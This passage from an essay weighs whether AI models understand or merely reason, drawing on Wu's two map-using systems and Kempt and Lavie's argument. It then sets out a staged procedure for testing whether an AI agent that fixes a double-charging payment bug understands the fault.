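Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, accepts for the sake of argument that a model has a meaningful representation and reasons with it successfully, and asks what else we may conclude. In Wu's example, two systems have the same correct map of six towns and the same method for finding the shortest route. They give identical answers to every question about those towns, including ones nobody has asked before. Both then receive reports of which of the 15 possible roads between six towns in another region exist. One system draws a new map, and the other keeps using the old one.

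No number of questions about the first six towns could have revealed this difference. A system that applies one structure well may therefore still be unable to learn another. Wu adds that a system might adopt a new rule when someone states it in full but fail to work it out from examples. It might also learn from examples that someone else has chosen but be unable to choose useful ones itself.

The argument also supports claims about untested cases. If we know how the route-finding method works and that the map is correct, we can expect correct answers about routes that nobody has tried. Similarly, understanding the network's procedure for adding on a clock gives us reason to trust its answers to new sums, but not to think that the trained network could discover multiplication from a few examples.

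Wu's two systems are imaginary, so they don't show that any real model lacks the ability to learn new structures. A model that did lack it might still understand some things, just as a mechanic who could no longer learn about new engines might still understand the ones she knows. But it would be misleading to tell someone whose car has a new kind of engine that the mechanic understands engines.

Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, argue that models can reason without understanding. Models that write out intermediate steps can test them, notice mistakes and arrive at new conclusions. Kempt and Lavie think this counts as reasoning even if the models learned it by imitating people, since people also use methods whose principles they don't grasp. They conclude that many reasoning tasks don't require understanding, but that models without it will remain brittle and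 make mistakes of common sense.

If Kempt and Lavie are right, a chain of sensible steps that leads to a correct answer is weaker evidence of understanding than it looks. Their denial that models understand is less convincing. They take understanding in the demanding sense to involve mental states or representations and say that models have neither, but Othello-GPT is good evidence that a model can have representations, at least of a small and closed world. They could still insist that understanding requires mental states, but then none of the tests described here would settle the dispute.

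### Assessing an agent that repairs software

Suppose an online shop sometimes charges customers twice, and its owners ask an AI agent to fix the program. The agent explains that when the payment service takes more than ten seconds to reply, the program treats the request as failed and sends it again. The payment service then processes the repeated request as a new payment. The agent's fix attaches the order number to every request so that the payment service can detect and ignore repeats.

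The engineers should first check the repair and the explanation separately, because the checks are easy and there is little point in asking whether the agent understands a false explanation. To test the repair, they delay the payment service's replies by 15 seconds in a copy of the system and see whether the old program charges twice and the repaired one charges once. To test the explanation, they keep the delay but stop the old program from resending requests. If the double charges disappear, resending was part of the cause, as the agent said.

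Next, the engineers ask the agent to predict the effects of 20 changes without running the program. They choose the changes so that half lead to a double charge. For example, if the payment service remembered order numbers for only five seconds, the repaired program would again charge twice, because it waits ten seconds before resending. If replies took nine seconds, even the old program would charge only once. An agent that guessed would get 18 or more right only about once in 5,000 attempts. If the agent does badly, they can let it run the program and ask again, to see whether it can discover by testing what it failed to predict.

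The third test uses newly written programs, so the agent can't have read about them. In some, the cause is the same but the fault looks different, as when a hotel's system books two rooms because a confirmation arrives late. In others, the fault looks the same but has a different cause. One shop might charge twice because a customer who clicks twice creates two orders, each with its own number. Attaching order numbers would fix the hotel's problem but not this one. The engineers need several programs of each type, since a single failure might be a slip.

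Testing what guides the repair is worthwhile only after that, because it takes more work and the engineers first need to know which successes they are trying to explain. They can replace the agent's diagnosis with a different one before the agent edits the program and see whether the repair changes to match. If the developer gives them access to the model, they can also look for internal features that represent resent requests and suppress those features. If the diagnosis, the predictions and the repair then all change in the appropriate way, while the agent's other work stays the same, they probably have a common source.

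| Test | If the agent succeeds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Repair and explanation | "It repaired this fault and explained it correctly." | Credit whichever of the two was right, and stop if neither was. |
| Predictions | "It understands how these factors affect this fault." | "It gave a correct explanation but couldn't say what follows from it." |
| New programs | "It understands faults caused by resent requests, in programs like these." | If it attaches order numbers everywhere: "It matches a familiar symptom to a familiar repair." |
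| Changed diagnosis or internal features | "The same grasp of the fault probably lies behind its explanation and its repair." | "We don't know what guides its repairs." The earlier results still stand. |

A failure in the last test is the hardest to interpret, since the agent may still be acting on an internal diagnosis that the engineers haven't found.

If the owners plan to switch to a payment service the agent has never encountered, they need one more test. They can give the agent the new service's manual, or give it only records of past payments and have it work out the rules. Success with the manual would justify letting the agent work on the new service when the manual is accurate. The owners would be justified in relying on it when the manual is wrong only if it succeeded with the records alone.
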